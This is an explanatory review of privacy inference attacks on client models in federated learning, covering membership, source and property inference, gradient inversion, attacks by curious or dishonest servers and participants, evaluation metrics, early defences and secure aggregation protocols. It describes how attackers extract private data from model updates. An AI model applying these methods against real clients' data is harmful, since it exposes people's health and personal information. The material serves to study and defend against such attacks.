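# Inference attacks on client models in federated learning, and the defences against them

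## What a client sends, who sees it and what can be inferred

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or organisations hold and do not want to pool. A coordinating server sends the model to the data holders, called clients. Each client trains its copy on its own data and sends back the result. The server averages the results into a new shared model, the global model, and sends it out for the next round. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), working at Google, named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, because the photos people take and the text they type would make good training data, but much of it, such as passwords and private messages, is too private to store in a data centre. By 2019 Google was training parts of its Gboard keyboard this way and Apple its QuickType keyboard,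 according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), a survey that grew out of a workshop at Google.

The client keeps its raw data and sends an update, a list of numbers computed from those data. Privacy depends on how much of the data someone can recover from the update. McMahan and colleagues argued that an update cannot hold more information than the data behind it and will generally hold much less. They acknowledged in a footnote, however, that with a simple text model that treats a message as a bag of words, the parameters that change can be exactly those of the words the user typed. They considered dense networks, in which each record changes nearly all the parameters, a harder target, though not a safe one.

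### One round of federated averaging

A model of this kind is a long list of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of the model's error on the training data.

A round begins when the server picks some of the available clients. (A phone usually qualifies only while it is idle, plugged in and on unmetered wi-fi.) The server sends them the current global model, wₜ, with a training program. Client k then works through its own nₖ records in small batches. For each batch it computes the gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter would raise the loss, and moves every parameter a little the other way. It may pass over all its records several times. The outcome is its client model, wₖ, and the client returns either that or the difference wₖ − wₜ, its update. For privacy the choice hardly matters, since the server knows wₜ and can turn one into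 the other. The server then takes the weighted average

wₜ₊₁ = Σₖ (nₖ / n) · wₖ

where the sum runs over the clients picked for that round and n is the number of records they hold between them. A client with twice the data has twice the say. (The 2017 pseudocode writes the sum over all clients; Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning*, give the version restricted to the selected ones.)

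In a simpler variant, FedSGD, each client takes a single step and sends the gradient itself. Many attacks assume FedSGD, because one gradient is easier to work backwards from than the sum of many steps, so the variant matters when comparing their results.

McMahan and colleagues averaged two small networks that read handwritten digits, each trained on a different set of 600 examples. The average did better on the full training set than either network alone when both started from the same random parameters, but it did badly when they started from different ones. Every client in a round therefore starts from the same global model, and anyone who knows that model can convert a client model into an update.

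Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In the cross-device setting, the clients are phones or other small devices. There may be billions of them, and the server picks between 50 and 5,000 for each round, of which at least one in twenty drops out. Training takes 500 to 10,000 rounds, but a given phone will probably take part only once. In the cross-silo setting, the clients are 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, that are nearly always online and can join every round. *Federated Learning Privacy* (Zhao, Bagchi and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual number per round as 100 to 1,000 devices or 5 to 10 institutions. *Source Inference Attacks* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) cites a case in which hospitals jointly trained a COVID-19 model on chest scans.

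### Who sees what

The server typically averages unencrypted models, as *Evaluating Selective Encryption Against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2025) points out, so it can read each client's model before combining them. No other party has access to all of the individual models.

| Party | What it sees | When |
|---|---|---|
| Server | Each selected client's model, separately, and every global model | Every round |
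| Another client | The global model and its own client model | Only the rounds it joins |
| Eavesdropper | What it intercepts: the global model on its way out, a client model on its way back, or both | While it is listening |
| Engineers and analysts | Whatever the operator releases to them, possibly successive global models from several training runs | During or after training |
| User of the finished product | The final model, or only its answers | After training |

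According to *On Model Protection in Federated Learning against Eavesdropping Attacks* (2025), eavesdroppers are the least studied attackers. They are also the easiest to stop, because ordinary encrypted connections, like those that protect web traffic, keep them from reading what clients send. These connections don't protect against the server, which decrypts what it receives. *Exploring CKKS Parameter Trade-offs for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) therefore assumes that all links are encrypted but still treats the server as a possible attacker. Hiding individual client models from the server requires a further defence, such as secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server learn only their sum.

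A model with a single parameter shows how much more the server sees than a fellow client does. Suppose the parameter starts the round at 1.00, and three hospitals with equally many records return 1.30, 0.90 and 1.10. The server has all three numbers and can subtract 1.00 from each to get the updates: +0.30, −0.10 and +0.10. It sends out only the mean, 1.10.

The first hospital knows the mean, 1.10, and its own value, 1.30. The three values sum to 3.30, so the other two sum to 2.00 and average 1.00. It can't work out the individual values from this, because the others may have returned 0.90 and 1.10, or 0.50 and 1.50, or both may have returned the parameter unchanged. In fact they moved it by equal amounts in opposite directions, so their changes cancel in the average.

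With only two hospitals, one can recover the other's model exactly by subtraction. If they return 1.30 and 0.90, the mean is again 1.10, and the first hospital can compute 2 × 1.10 − 1.30 = 0.90, which is the second hospital's model. The same calculation works for each parameter of a real network, provided the attacker knows how the server weights the two clients. Melis, Song and colleagues (2018) used this method for the attacks in *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning*. The attacking participant saves successive global models, takes their difference and subtracts its own contribution. What remains is the other participant's contribution or, in a larger group, the combined contribution of all the others.

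Clients that share what they know can infer more than one client can alone. If the first two of the three hospitals share their models, they can subtract both from the total and recover the third hospital's model, 3.30 − 1.30 − 0.90 = 1.10. Yıldırım and colleagues therefore take a coalition of all clients but one as their worst case, and they find that in federated training without encryption such a coalition can isolate whatever the last client sends. On phones the subtraction usually fails because it requires two successive global models, and a phone that joins a single round receives the model it starts from but not the average it helped to make.

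What a party can infer depends on both what it sees and whether it follows the protocol. An honest-but-curious party follows the protocol and tries to learn what it can from what it legitimately receives. According to *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025), an honest-but-curious server does not modify the model, the loss function, the training procedure or anything that runs on the client. The paper describes this as the assumption underlying most deployed systems. A dishonest server can send different models to different clients, or insert components that make the returned updates easier to read. *Dealing Doubt* (Shi, Kotevska and colleagues, 2024) catalogues both methods, among others. *No More Guessing* (2026) assumes a more limited attacker that changes the parameter values but not the architecture, and clients that apply whatever they receive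 without checking it.

*Practical Feasibility* cites findings that a server's tampering leaves anomalies which a client can detect by inspecting the model or its gradients, and for that reason treats dishonest servers as a separate threat with its own remedies. This protection depends on the client actually inspecting them. On a phone, the software that would do so often comes from the company that runs the server, so it seems more realistic to assume that the parameters go unchecked. A hospital with its own engineers is better placed to check them.

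Clients can also cheat, for instance by submitting an update that makes the honest participants' updates in the next round reveal more. The distinction between curious and dishonest clients is not always clear. Melis and colleagues describe a participant who adds a second task to his local training so that the joint model gets better at separating data with and without the trait he wants to infer. They still count him as honest-but-curious, because every message he sends is well formed and the protocol doesn't restrict what he trains on.

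### Why a client model gives away more than the average

On phones, a client model is trained on one person's records. Yıldırım and colleagues chose that setting over the institutional one for their privacy estimates because they expected protection to be harder there. A hospital's model combines data from its patients, but from far fewer people than the global model does. A client also trains on a small set, often several times over, so its model can fit those records closely, which is called overfitting. Hu and colleagues found that the success of their attack depended directly on overfitting, which came mainly from non-IID data, meaning data whose distribution differs from client to client, as is normal in federated learning.

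The server knows which client sent each model, so it can compare clients. Given a record from the training data, the attack by Hu and colleagues computes the loss on that record under each client's model and picks the client with the lowest loss. They use a Bayesian argument to show that this client is the most probable owner. In one experiment the method was right 67.1% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Another client cannot run this attack because it has only the global model. It may learn that the training photos include a certain person, but it can't tell which client holds the photos unless it has outside knowledge. Melis and colleagues give the example of a face that appears just after a new participant has joined.

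When the clients are phones, the server is less certain to know who sent each update. McMahan and colleagues observed that averaging does not require this information, so an operator could route updates through an anonymising network such as Tor. The server would still receive a model trained on one person's data, and its contents may identify that person.

The server also receives a new version of a client's model in every round the client joins. A hospital that joins 300 rounds sends 300 versions, and the way the loss on one record changes across them can reveal more than any single version. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls attacks that use this history "trajectory-based". Other clients can track only the global model in this way. The server's advantage applies mostly to institutions, since a phone that takes part once sends only one version. The risks also differ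 because a phone's model concerns one person, while a hospital's covers thousands of patients.

Finally, averaging dilutes each client's update. The first hospital moved its parameter by 0.30, which shifted the mean by 0.10. Among 1,000 equal clients, the same move would shift the mean by 0.0003, and the mean would also include 999 other updates. The server sees each client model before averaging. Dilution protects less than these figures suggest, because it works best on signals that other clients' updates can mask or cancel. In the experiments of Melis and colleagues, some online reviewers could still be recognised from the combined updates of up to 30 participants, probably because nobody else used the same combinations of words. The gap between server and client attackers was first measured between 2017 and 2019.

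### What an attacker can infer

A useful diagnostic model has to reflect something about patients in general, for example that a certain shadow on a scan tends to mean pneumonia, so not everything a model reveals is a breach of privacy. For Melis and colleagues, a breach requires at least that the attacker learn more about the training records than about other cases of the same class. That standard rules out some demonstrations, such as using a face-recognition model to generate a likeness of one of its subjects. The likeness shows what the class looks like and need not match any photo in the training set.

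Membership inference determines whether a given record was in the training data. If a model was trained on the records of cancer patients, finding that someone's record was among them suggests that this person has cancer. The attacker must already have the record, or a good copy, and gains one bit of information about it. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) calls membership inference the most general form of leakage. A variant, which *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) lists as subject inference, determines whether any of a person's records, such as a patient's scans, were used in training.

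Source inference determines which client held a training record. If several hospitals train a COVID-19 model together, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals that they had a test. Learning which hospital held the record also reveals where they were tested, and so roughly where they live. Hu and colleagues fear this could expose people from badly affected regions to discrimination.

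In property inference, an attacker learns a trait of a client's data set, often one unrelated to the task. Melis and colleagues trained a model to predict the scores in online reviews of health services, and could tell from the updates which kind of specialist a batch of reviews was about, such as a psychiatrist or a urologist. If the reviews are all by one person, an attacker who learns this comes close to knowing what that person is being treated for.

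Attribute inference fills in a hidden field of one record. Someone who knows a patient's age, sex and diagnosis could try values for the missing field, perhaps HIV status, and see which one the model fits best. Reconstruction, or gradient inversion, rebuilds training examples. An attacker could use a hospital's update to produce an image close to a scan in the hospital's training data. In the basic method, the attacker starts from random noise, computes the gradient it would have produced, and adjusts the noise until that gradient matches the client's.

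### How to score an attack

A membership attack usually gives each record a score and classifies it as a member of the training data if the score crosses a threshold. The simplest score is the model's loss on the record, which works because training lowers the loss on the records it uses. To test an attack, researchers train a model on part of a data set, run the attack on records from inside and outside that part, and count how many it classifies correctly.

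The true-positive rate is the share of members that the attack finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of non-members that it wrongly labels as members. Loosening the threshold raises both. Plotting one against the other for every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The AUC is also the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member.

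Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that AUC and accuracy are the wrong things to measure because both are averages. They compare two hypothetical attacks. Attack A is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random on the rest. Attack B is right 50.05% of the time on every user. Both have the same overall accuracy, but B is practically useless, while A is a serious privacy breach for the users it can identify.

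They then tested the loss attack on an image classifier, with 25,000 training images as members and 25,000 others as non-members. Its overall accuracy was 60%, but among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which it rated most likely to be members, only 48% were. At a false-positive rate of 0.1% it found no members. It was better at recognising non-members, and was always right about the 1% of images with the highest loss.

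Balanced accuracy can mislead in medicine, where most people are not in any given data set. Suppose an insurer checks 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom are in the training data. An attack that flags 60% of members and 40% of non-members has a balanced accuracy of 60%, but here it flags 600 members and 39,600 non-members, so only about one flag in 67 is correct. An attack that flags 10% of members and 0.1% of non-members has a lower balanced accuracy, about 55%, but it flags 100 members and 99 non-members, so about half its flags are correct.

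Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the true-positive rate at a fixed low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. Their attack, LiRA, accounts for some records being easy to fit whether or not the model trained on them. It trains many comparison models, some with the record and some without, and checks which group's losses on that record are more like the target model's. At low false-positive rates, it found ten times as many members as earlier attacks.

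To infer whether a client trained on a particular record, a server in federated learning can use the other clients' models from the same round as rough comparisons, without training any itself. Those models started from the same point and, unless another client holds a copy of the record, trained without it. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2024) report in their survey, *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning*, that one attack became significantly stronger when it used other clients' models as well as its target's.

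In federated learning, the non-members of one client's training set include other clients' records as well as records from outside the federation. If an attacker wants to know whether a record belongs to hospital A, for example, records that hospital B contributed are also non-members. In *United We Defend*, Bai and colleagues show that, without any defence, hospital B's records are harder to tell from A's than outside records are, because the shared model has also trained on them. An attack that separates A's records well from outside records may therefore be much weaker at telling one hospital's patients from another's, so an AUC is hard to interpret without knowing which non-members were used to calculate it.

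## 2017 to 2019: the first measurements of leakage from client updates

### The original argument

McMahan and colleagues based their privacy case for federated averaging on how little a client sends. The update, they wrote, is the minimum needed to improve one particular model, the server has no reason to keep it after applying it, and it can never contain more information than the raw data. The last claim follows from the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. If a client computes its update U from its data X, and S is any secret about that client, then

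I(S; U) ≤ I(S; X)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. Computing something from the data can lose information about the secret but can't add any.

The inequality doesn't guarantee privacy, because it only limits an update to revealing no more than the raw data do. An update that copied someone's messages word for word would satisfy it. Privacy depends on the further claim that updates "generally contain much less", which McMahan and colleagues neither proved nor measured. An update can also be larger than the data, so it need not leave anything out. In one of their experiments, each client trained a network with 1,663,370 parameters on 600 images of handwritten digits. The images were 28 by 28 pixels each, or about 470,000 numbers in total, so the update was more than three times as long as the data.

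They acknowledged that the strength of the benefit depends on what the updates contain, and they left stronger guarantees, from differential privacy or cryptography, to future work. *Federated Optimization* (2016) makes the same argument, warns that updates may still contain private information, and suggests adding noise on the device if the server might be malicious.

Other parts of the case have weakened too. Clients have to trust the operator to discard their updates. By 2024 McMahan and Daniel Ramage, a co-author of the 2017 paper, belonged to a Google group that called basic federated learning "an incomplete privacy story". Eichner, Ramage and colleagues (2024), in *Confidential Federated Computations*, pointed out that a dishonest operator might log individual updates before combining them. Sending updates without the sender's name, as McMahan and colleagues had proposed, also hides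 less than it seems to. In *IntraShuffler* (2026), an attacker sees only shuffled updates to which the clients have added noise, and links those from the same client by matching each update with the most similar ones from other rounds. This gets easier as clients add less noise.

### Words and places in the embedding layer

McMahan and colleagues conceded in a footnote that some updates to a very simple text model reveal typed words. Melis and colleagues showed that deep networks have the same problem.

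A network can't do arithmetic on words, so a text model starts with an embedding layer, a table with one row of numbers for each word in its vocabulary. In one experiment in "Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning", on reviews of health services, the table had 5,000 rows of 100 numbers. The network looks up only the rows for the words in the current batch of reviews. The other rows don't affect the loss, so their gradient is exactly zero. Anyone who sees the gradient can therefore list the words in the batch by checking which rows are not zero. If the row for "psychiatrist" is not zero, somebody in the batch wrote "psychiatrist". With location data, the rows stand for places, and the list shows where people went.

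To test membership, the attacker keeps the word list from every round and declares a review a member if any one list contains all its words. The test never misses a member, since the batch that contained a training review must include all its words. It does raise false alarms, because a large batch can contain every word of a review that nobody trained on.

Melis and colleagues split the data evenly between two parties, one of them the attacker, and trained for 3,000 steps. With batches of 32 health reviews, 92% of the records the attacker flagged were members. With batches of 512, the figure fell to 62%. On check-ins from the location app Foursquare, where a record is the set of places one user visited, it fell from 99% with batches of 100 to 62% with batches of 2,000.

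Adding up the updates of several clients, as secure aggregation does, doesn't hide which words they used. A row that is zero for every client stays zero in the sum, while a row that any client changed will almost certainly differ from zero. The combined list of words is longer, so there are more false alarms, and the attacker no longer knows who used which word. But a rare word, such as the name of an unusual illness, still shows up.

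Bai and colleagues note in their survey that the attack needs an embedding layer, so it doesn't work on images or tables of numbers. Later membership attacks, which compare a record's own gradient with the client's update, don't have this restriction. The attack also recovers only a list of words, whereas a curious operator can now extract full training examples from an update, according to *SoK* (2025), a review of data minimisation in machine learning.

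### Traits that have nothing to do with the task

Melis and colleagues built another attack, which detects whether the data behind an update have a certain trait, such as photos of people wearing sunglasses. The attacker collects photos of people with and without sunglasses. In each round, it computes the updates that the current global model would produce on batches of each kind. It then trains an ordinary classifier on these labelled updates. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, usually worked best. Given the target's real update, the classifier estimates the probability that the batch behind it had the trait. To judge a whole data set, the attacker averages these probabilities over the rounds. Training the classifier took less than a minute on average and didn't require a graphics card.

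When the joint model was trained to tell men from women in photos of faces, the attack perfectly separated batches of photos of Black people from other batches (AUC 1.0). The correlation between the gender and race labels was −0.005, so recording race did not help the model with that task. Across sixteen combinations of task and trait, the lowest AUC was 0.91.

The set-up favoured the attacker, because half of the target's batches contained only photos with the trait. The attack got weaker when Melis and colleagues mixed photos without the trait into those batches. But with five people's faces as the traits, the AUC stayed above 0.8 for three of them when only half the photos in a batch showed the person.

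The network's lower layers grouped photos by race, and only its higher layers grouped them by gender. The model had learned many features besides the one it was trained to predict, and the gradients contained information about all of them. Overfitting did not cause this leakage. On a collection of student essays and reviews, the joint model kept improving on texts it hadn't seen, yet the attack inferred the author's gender with an AUC of 0.98 after two passes over the data. A defence that only stops a model from memorising its records would probably not stop this attack.

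In all these tests the attacker was the target's only fellow participant, so it could subtract its own contribution and recover the target's update, which a server sees for every client. The two-party results are therefore a fair estimate of what a server could learn from a client that sends the gradient of a single batch. Under federated averaging a client sends the combined result of many batches, which makes the signal weaker. Melis and colleagues tested this with three and five participants, where 80% of the target's photos showed one person. They could detect two of the faces they tried. The attack failed for two others, perhaps because the network had no internal feature that distinguished those faces. When each participant sent single-batch gradients, the AUC for inferring traits from face photos was still around 0.8 with 12 participants, but it dropped with more.

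How much property inference matters depends on who the client is. According to *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025), it is usually a minor risk because it reveals something about a whole data set rather than a particular person. The exception is federated learning when a client's data are about one person or a few, such as health measurements on a phone. This distinction seems right for phones, but the data set of a hospital or small clinic can also be sensitive as a whole, for instance if it shows that the clinic mostly treats addiction.

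The classifier by Melis and colleagues needs examples of the trait and, in its strongest form, a clean update from a single client. The newer attack in *IntraShuffler* infers coarse properties of a client's data from noisy, anonymous updates.

### Early defences

Melis and colleagues tried four defences. None of them worked well, and one made things worse.

Reza Shokri and Vitaly Shmatikov had earlier proposed that participants share only part of each update, which also saves bandwidth. Melis and colleagues, including Shmatikov, tested partial sharing in a two-party experiment on the student texts. When the parties shared everything, the attack detected whether a batch came from students in Antwerp, the most common home region, with an AUC of 0.93. When they shared 10%, the AUC fell to 0.84. For gender it fell from 0.93 to 0.90, and for whether the reviews were truthful, from 0.99 to 0.94.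 Evidently a trait affects so many parameters that a tenth of them is nearly enough to detect it.

Another defence is to restrict the vocabulary to common words, so that the embedding layer has fewer rows that can reveal a client's data. Cutting the vocabulary from 4,000 words to 500 lowered the precision of the membership test on the student texts from 0.94 to 0.82, and the joint model's AUC from 0.91 to 0.84. On Foursquare, going from 30,000 places to 1,000 lowered the attack's precision to 0.52. The defence worked there because it left the model, which was meant to predict a user's gender, with nothing to learn, and the model's AUC fell from 0.64 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

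Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training to reduce overfitting, strengthened the attack instead of weakening it. When Melis and colleagues raised the share of units switched off from 10% to 90%, the AUC for inferring the text writers' region rose from 0.94 to 0.99. They attribute this to dropout making the remaining features more informative and participants' updates more distinct.

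Client-level noise, a form of differential privacy that hides any one participant's whole contribution, in theory limits every attack in "Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning". The paper reports that when this noise was used to train a gender classifier on face photos, training did not converge for any number of participants tried, up to 30. The noise needed per participant shrinks as the number of participants grows, and earlier successes had relied on thousands of them. Noise that hides only single records works with fewer participants, but it doesn't stop an attacker from inferring a trait that many records share. So in 2018 a group of 20 hospitals, for example, had no workable protection against this kind of inference.

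### Reading membership from gradients

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning*, wanted a membership attack that would work on any deep network. They objected that the attack by Melis and colleagues required word embeddings, very small batches and an update after every batch. In their own experiments, clients sent an update after each full pass over their data.

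The attack by Nasr and colleagues uses the fact that lowering the loss on the training records also pushes the gradient of that loss towards zero on those records, but not on others. An attacker who has the model and a candidate record can compute the gradient on that record and check its size. A network with millions of parameters produces a gradient with millions of entries, and Nasr and colleagues argued that such a long vector can't behave the same on members and non-members of the training set, even when the model's predictions do.

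The attack computes the following for each candidate record:

- the output of every layer, including the final prediction
- the loss, and the record's true label
- the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters of each layer

Small neural networks process each of these separately, and a final network combines the results into a probability that the record is a member. An attacker with several versions of the model feeds them all in together, so that the attack can detect how the values change over time.

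Access to gradients made the attack more accurate. Against DenseNet, a publicly available image classifier that was right on 82% of new images, an attack that used only the model's predictions had an accuracy of 67.7% in the results table, although the introduction gives 54.5%. With gradients, the accuracy rose to 74.3%. Gradients added only about two percentage points on ResNet, which has 1.7 million parameters to DenseNet's 25.6 million. Nasr and colleagues think the larger network's spare capacity lets it memorise more.

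The attacker had to train its own networks on known members, and in the federated experiments it knew half of each client's data, which few real attackers would. Nasr and colleagues also built a version that scores unlabelled records, sorts them into two groups, and takes the group with the smaller gradients to be the members. On single, centrally trained models, this lost at most about three percentage points of accuracy. They did not report the same comparison for federated learning, so it is unknown whether the loss would be as small there.

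### Why later snapshots leak more

The server could save a client's model after every round, but for lack of computing power Nasr and colleagues used five versions at a time. Which five they chose mattered a great deal. On CIFAR100, a collection of small photos in 100 categories, with the network AlexNet, the server's accuracy was as follows:

| Five rounds observed | Accuracy of the server's attack |
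|---|---|
| Every 5th round up to round 25 | 57.4% |
| Every 10th round up to round 50 | 76.5% |
| Every 50th round up to round 250 | 79.5% |
| Every 50th round from round 100 to round 300 | 85.1% |

Early in training, a model learns what photos of a category have in common, which reveals little about any one photo. Later it fits the unusual photos, which it can do only by adapting to them individually.

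*Sharing Models or Coresets* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) repeated the attack with two clients and a data set of places that Foursquare users in Bangkok had visited. The attack was right 57.4% of the time after 33 rounds and 73.8% after 100. The joint model's accuracy rose only from 65.9% to 70% over the same rounds, so stopping early looks like a partial defence that would lose little accuracy. However, the attacker knew more than half the members and saw all the traffic between clients and server, and two clients is a very small federation.

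Attacks from 2021 onwards track simpler quantities across training rounds, such as a record's loss, which avoids most of the computation needed to train an attack network. One of them, FedMIA, adapts the LiRA test of Carlini and colleagues to federated learning, as Bai and colleagues describe in *United We Defend*.

### Attackers who interfere

A participant can also provoke the others into revealing what they hold. Nasr and colleagues had the attacker take a target record x and change the model so that it does worse on it:

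W ← W + γ · ∂Lₓ/∂W

Here W stands for the parameters, Lₓ for the loss on x, and γ for the step size. The method is called gradient ascent because it adds the gradient, which ordinary training subtracts. The attacker uploads the modified parameters, which become part of the next global model. If another client has x in its data, its training will sharply reduce the loss on x. If nobody has x, the loss stays high or drifts. Repeating this every round widens the gap in loss between members and non-members.

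*Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025) has since improved on this attack. The attackers train on the target records with deliberately wrong labels, then mix in ordinary gradients until their update differs from the honest updates no more than those differ from one another. On Texas hospital records, with the attackers knowing only their own updates, this method was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 77.3% for gradient ascent. Both figures come from each attack's best round, which a real attacker couldn't identify without already knowing the answers. All the attacks became less successful as more honest clients joined.

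A server, unlike a participant, can isolate a target client by never sending it the averaged model, so the client keeps training on its own. Averaging normally mixes other clients' updates into the model that the target trains next, which removes some of what the model has memorised. Without averaging, the client's model overfits to its own data while the client believes it is taking part in federated learning. A client that kept a copy of its last upload could notice that no one else's changes ever arrive, but the standard protocol has no such check.

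Newer attacks by dishonest servers take less time. In *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency* (2021), the server gets around secure aggregation by sending different models to different clients. In *Perfectly Accurate Membership Inference by a Dishonest Central Server in Federated Learning* (2022), the server uses a client's reply to a single model to decide whether that client holds a particular record.

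### The gap between server and participant

Nasr and colleagues ran the passive attack and gradient ascent from both positions, but the isolating attack only from the server's. The four participants held equal numbers of randomly drawn records. The datasets were CIFAR100, Texas hospital records (Texas100) and online customers' shopping histories (Purchase100). The table gives each attack's accuracy on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would score 50%.

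| Data set (network) | Server, watching only | Participant, watching only | Server, gradient ascent | Participant, gradient ascent | Server, isolating | Server, isolating with gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 (AlexNet) | 85.1% | 73.1% | 88.2% | 76.3% | 89.0% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR100 (DenseNet) | 79.2% | 72.2% | 82.1% | 76.7% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
| Texas100 | 66.4% | 62.4% | 69.5% | 66.4% | 69.3% | 71.7% |
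| Purchase100 | 72.4% | 65.8% | 75.4% | 69.8% | 75.3% | 82.5% |

Among attackers who only observe, the server scores 4 to 12 points higher than a participant, even though its task is harder. The server has to determine whether a record belongs to one particular client, while the participant only has to determine whether any of the other clients has it.

Averaging explains most of the difference, because it dilutes each client's contribution more as the group grows. On CIFAR100 with AlexNet, the participant's accuracy was 89.0% with two parties, 78.1% with three, 76.7% with four and 67.2% with five. The table has 73.1% for four, so differences of a few points between these figures are weak evidence. The isolating server's accuracy rose in every row when it kept the other clients' training out of the target's model, which supports the same explanation.

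The gap measured on CIFAR100 may be an underestimate. The dataset has too few photos for four separate sets of 30,000, so the participants' data overlapped in the tests of the participant's attack. A photo that several clients train on affects the average more, which helps an attacker who sees only the average.

Gradient ascent improves accuracy by 3 to 5 points in the two positions, a modest gain for the effort. Nasr and colleagues measured it on 100 members and 100 non-members at a time, and with so few records, accuracy can be off by about three points through chance alone. But the gain appears in all eight comparisons, so it is unlikely to be noise.

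These figures apply to a setting like four hospitals with thousands of records each, all taking part in every round, and they are average accuracies of the kind that Carlini and colleagues later criticised. They provide very little evidence about phones, because a phone that joins only once never sends the snapshots from late in training that made the server's attack on AlexNet so accurate.

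## 2017 to 2024: secure aggregation and its limits

The attacks by Melis, Nasr and their colleagues work best on a single client's update, but a server can train the model without reading individual updates. It needs only the sum of the updates and the total number of records behind them. Secure aggregation lets the server compute these totals while each client's contribution stays secret. In *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (2017), Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues published the protocol that most later work builds on or attacks. They had set out its construction step by step in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016).

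### Masks that cancel

Suppose three clients, A, B and C, have the updates 5, 2 and 4. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one of them adds to its update and the other subtracts. The mask is 7 for A and B, −3 for A and C, and 6 for B and C.

| Client | Update | Masks | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 7 + (−3) | 9 |
| B | 2 | − 7 + 6 | 1 |
| C | 4 | − (−3) − 6 | 1 |
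| Total | 11 | 0 | 11 |

The server receives 9, 1 and 1. These add up to 11, the same total as the true updates, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

With ordinary arithmetic, a masked value would still reveal something, since a client that sends 9 is unlikely to hold 5,000 if masks are small. The actual protocol uses modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. With 16 values, 0 to 15, the three clients still send 9, 1 and 1 (the mask −3 becomes 13). If they draw the masks at random from all 16 values, A's 9 could equally well hide any update from 0 to 15, so the server learns nothing from the 9 alone. The range must be large enough for the largest possible total, and clients have to scale and round their updates to whole numbers first.

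A mask has to be as long as the update, possibly millions of numbers, and every pair of clients needs its own. To avoid sending masks, each client creates a secret key and a matching public key, and the server passes the public keys between clients. Two clients can then use Diffie–Hellman key agreement, a standard technique, to compute the same secret number, each from its own secret key and the other's public key. The server can't compute this number from the public keys alone. Both clients feed it into a pseudorandom generator, which expands it into a long list of random-looking numbers that they use as their mask.

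### Clients that drop out

If C's phone loses its connection after A and B have sent their numbers, the server has 9 + 1 = 10, but A's and B's updates add up to 7. The extra 3 comes from the masks they shared with C (−3 and 6), which C's number would have cancelled.

Bonawitz and colleagues handle this with secret sharing, which splits a secret into pieces so that any t of them restore it and fewer than t reveal nothing. Before sending its update, each client splits its secret key this way and gives every other client a piece, encrypted so the server can't read it on the way. When C drops out, the server asks the remaining clients for their pieces of C's key, rebuilds C's masks and removes the 3.

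This repair can expose C's update if C was only slow. C's masked value of 1 may arrive after the server has rebuilt C's masks, which total −3, so the server can work out that the update is 1 + 3 = 4. Each client therefore adds a second, private mask and splits that into pieces too. The server may ask for the pieces of a client's key if the client dropped out, or of its private mask if it didn't. Honest clients never hand over pieces of both for the same client.

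A dishonest server might tell some clients that C has dropped out and others that it hasn't, hoping to collect enough pieces of both kinds. A higher t makes this harder, but a round fails if fewer than t clients stay to the end. In the 2016 version, t has to be more than half the clients if the server follows the protocol, two thirds if it may lie about who dropped out, and four fifths if it can also read the memory of a limited number of clients. According to *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*, the 2017 protocol tolerates just under a third of the clients colluding with a dishonest server.

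Below that limit, colluding clients can still help the server subtract their updates from the sum, as in the example of the three hospitals. The remaining sum combines fewer updates, so it hides each one less well.

Some later protocols hide less. James Bell and colleagues published a more efficient one in 2020, but Ma, Woods and colleagues point out in *Flamingo* (2023) that it lets a malicious server split the clients into groups and learn a separate sum for each. With 5,000 clients, of whom a fifth drop out and a fifth collude, the server can get two sums instead of one.

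### The cost, and the alternative of encryption

Masking adds no error to the sum beyond the rounding, but it does add traffic. With 1,024 clients, about a million parameters and 16-bit values, each client transfers 1.73 times as much data as it would without protection, according to the 2016 paper. Most of the increase comes from the extra bits in each masked value. The sum of 1,024 16-bit numbers can take up 26 bits, so every masked value needs 26 bits too. With 16,384 clients and about 17 million parameters, the factor is 1.98.

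The server's computing time depends heavily on dropouts, because it has to rebuild the masks that each missing client shared with all the others. *Communication-Computation Efficient Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (Choi, Sohn and colleagues, 2020) timed this for a small model of 10,000 parameters. It also tested a new variant in which each client exchanges keys with a random subset of the others.

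| Clients | Server time, no dropouts | Server time, 10% drop out | Same, with random subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 s | 10 s | 8 s |
| 300 | 0.08 s | 73 s | 37 s |
| 500 | 0.2 s | 330 s | 142 s |

These times come from a Python program, so how they grow matters more than their exact values. Ma and colleagues reduced the overhead further by letting clients reuse their secrets from round to round. In their test on handwritten characters, training took about 40 minutes, compared with roughly three and a half hours for the protocol by Bell and colleagues. Researchers are still working on dropouts. *Fundamental Limits of Information-Theoretic Secure Aggregation with User Dropouts in Federated Learning* (2026) gives a construction that recovers the sum for a range of dropout patterns.

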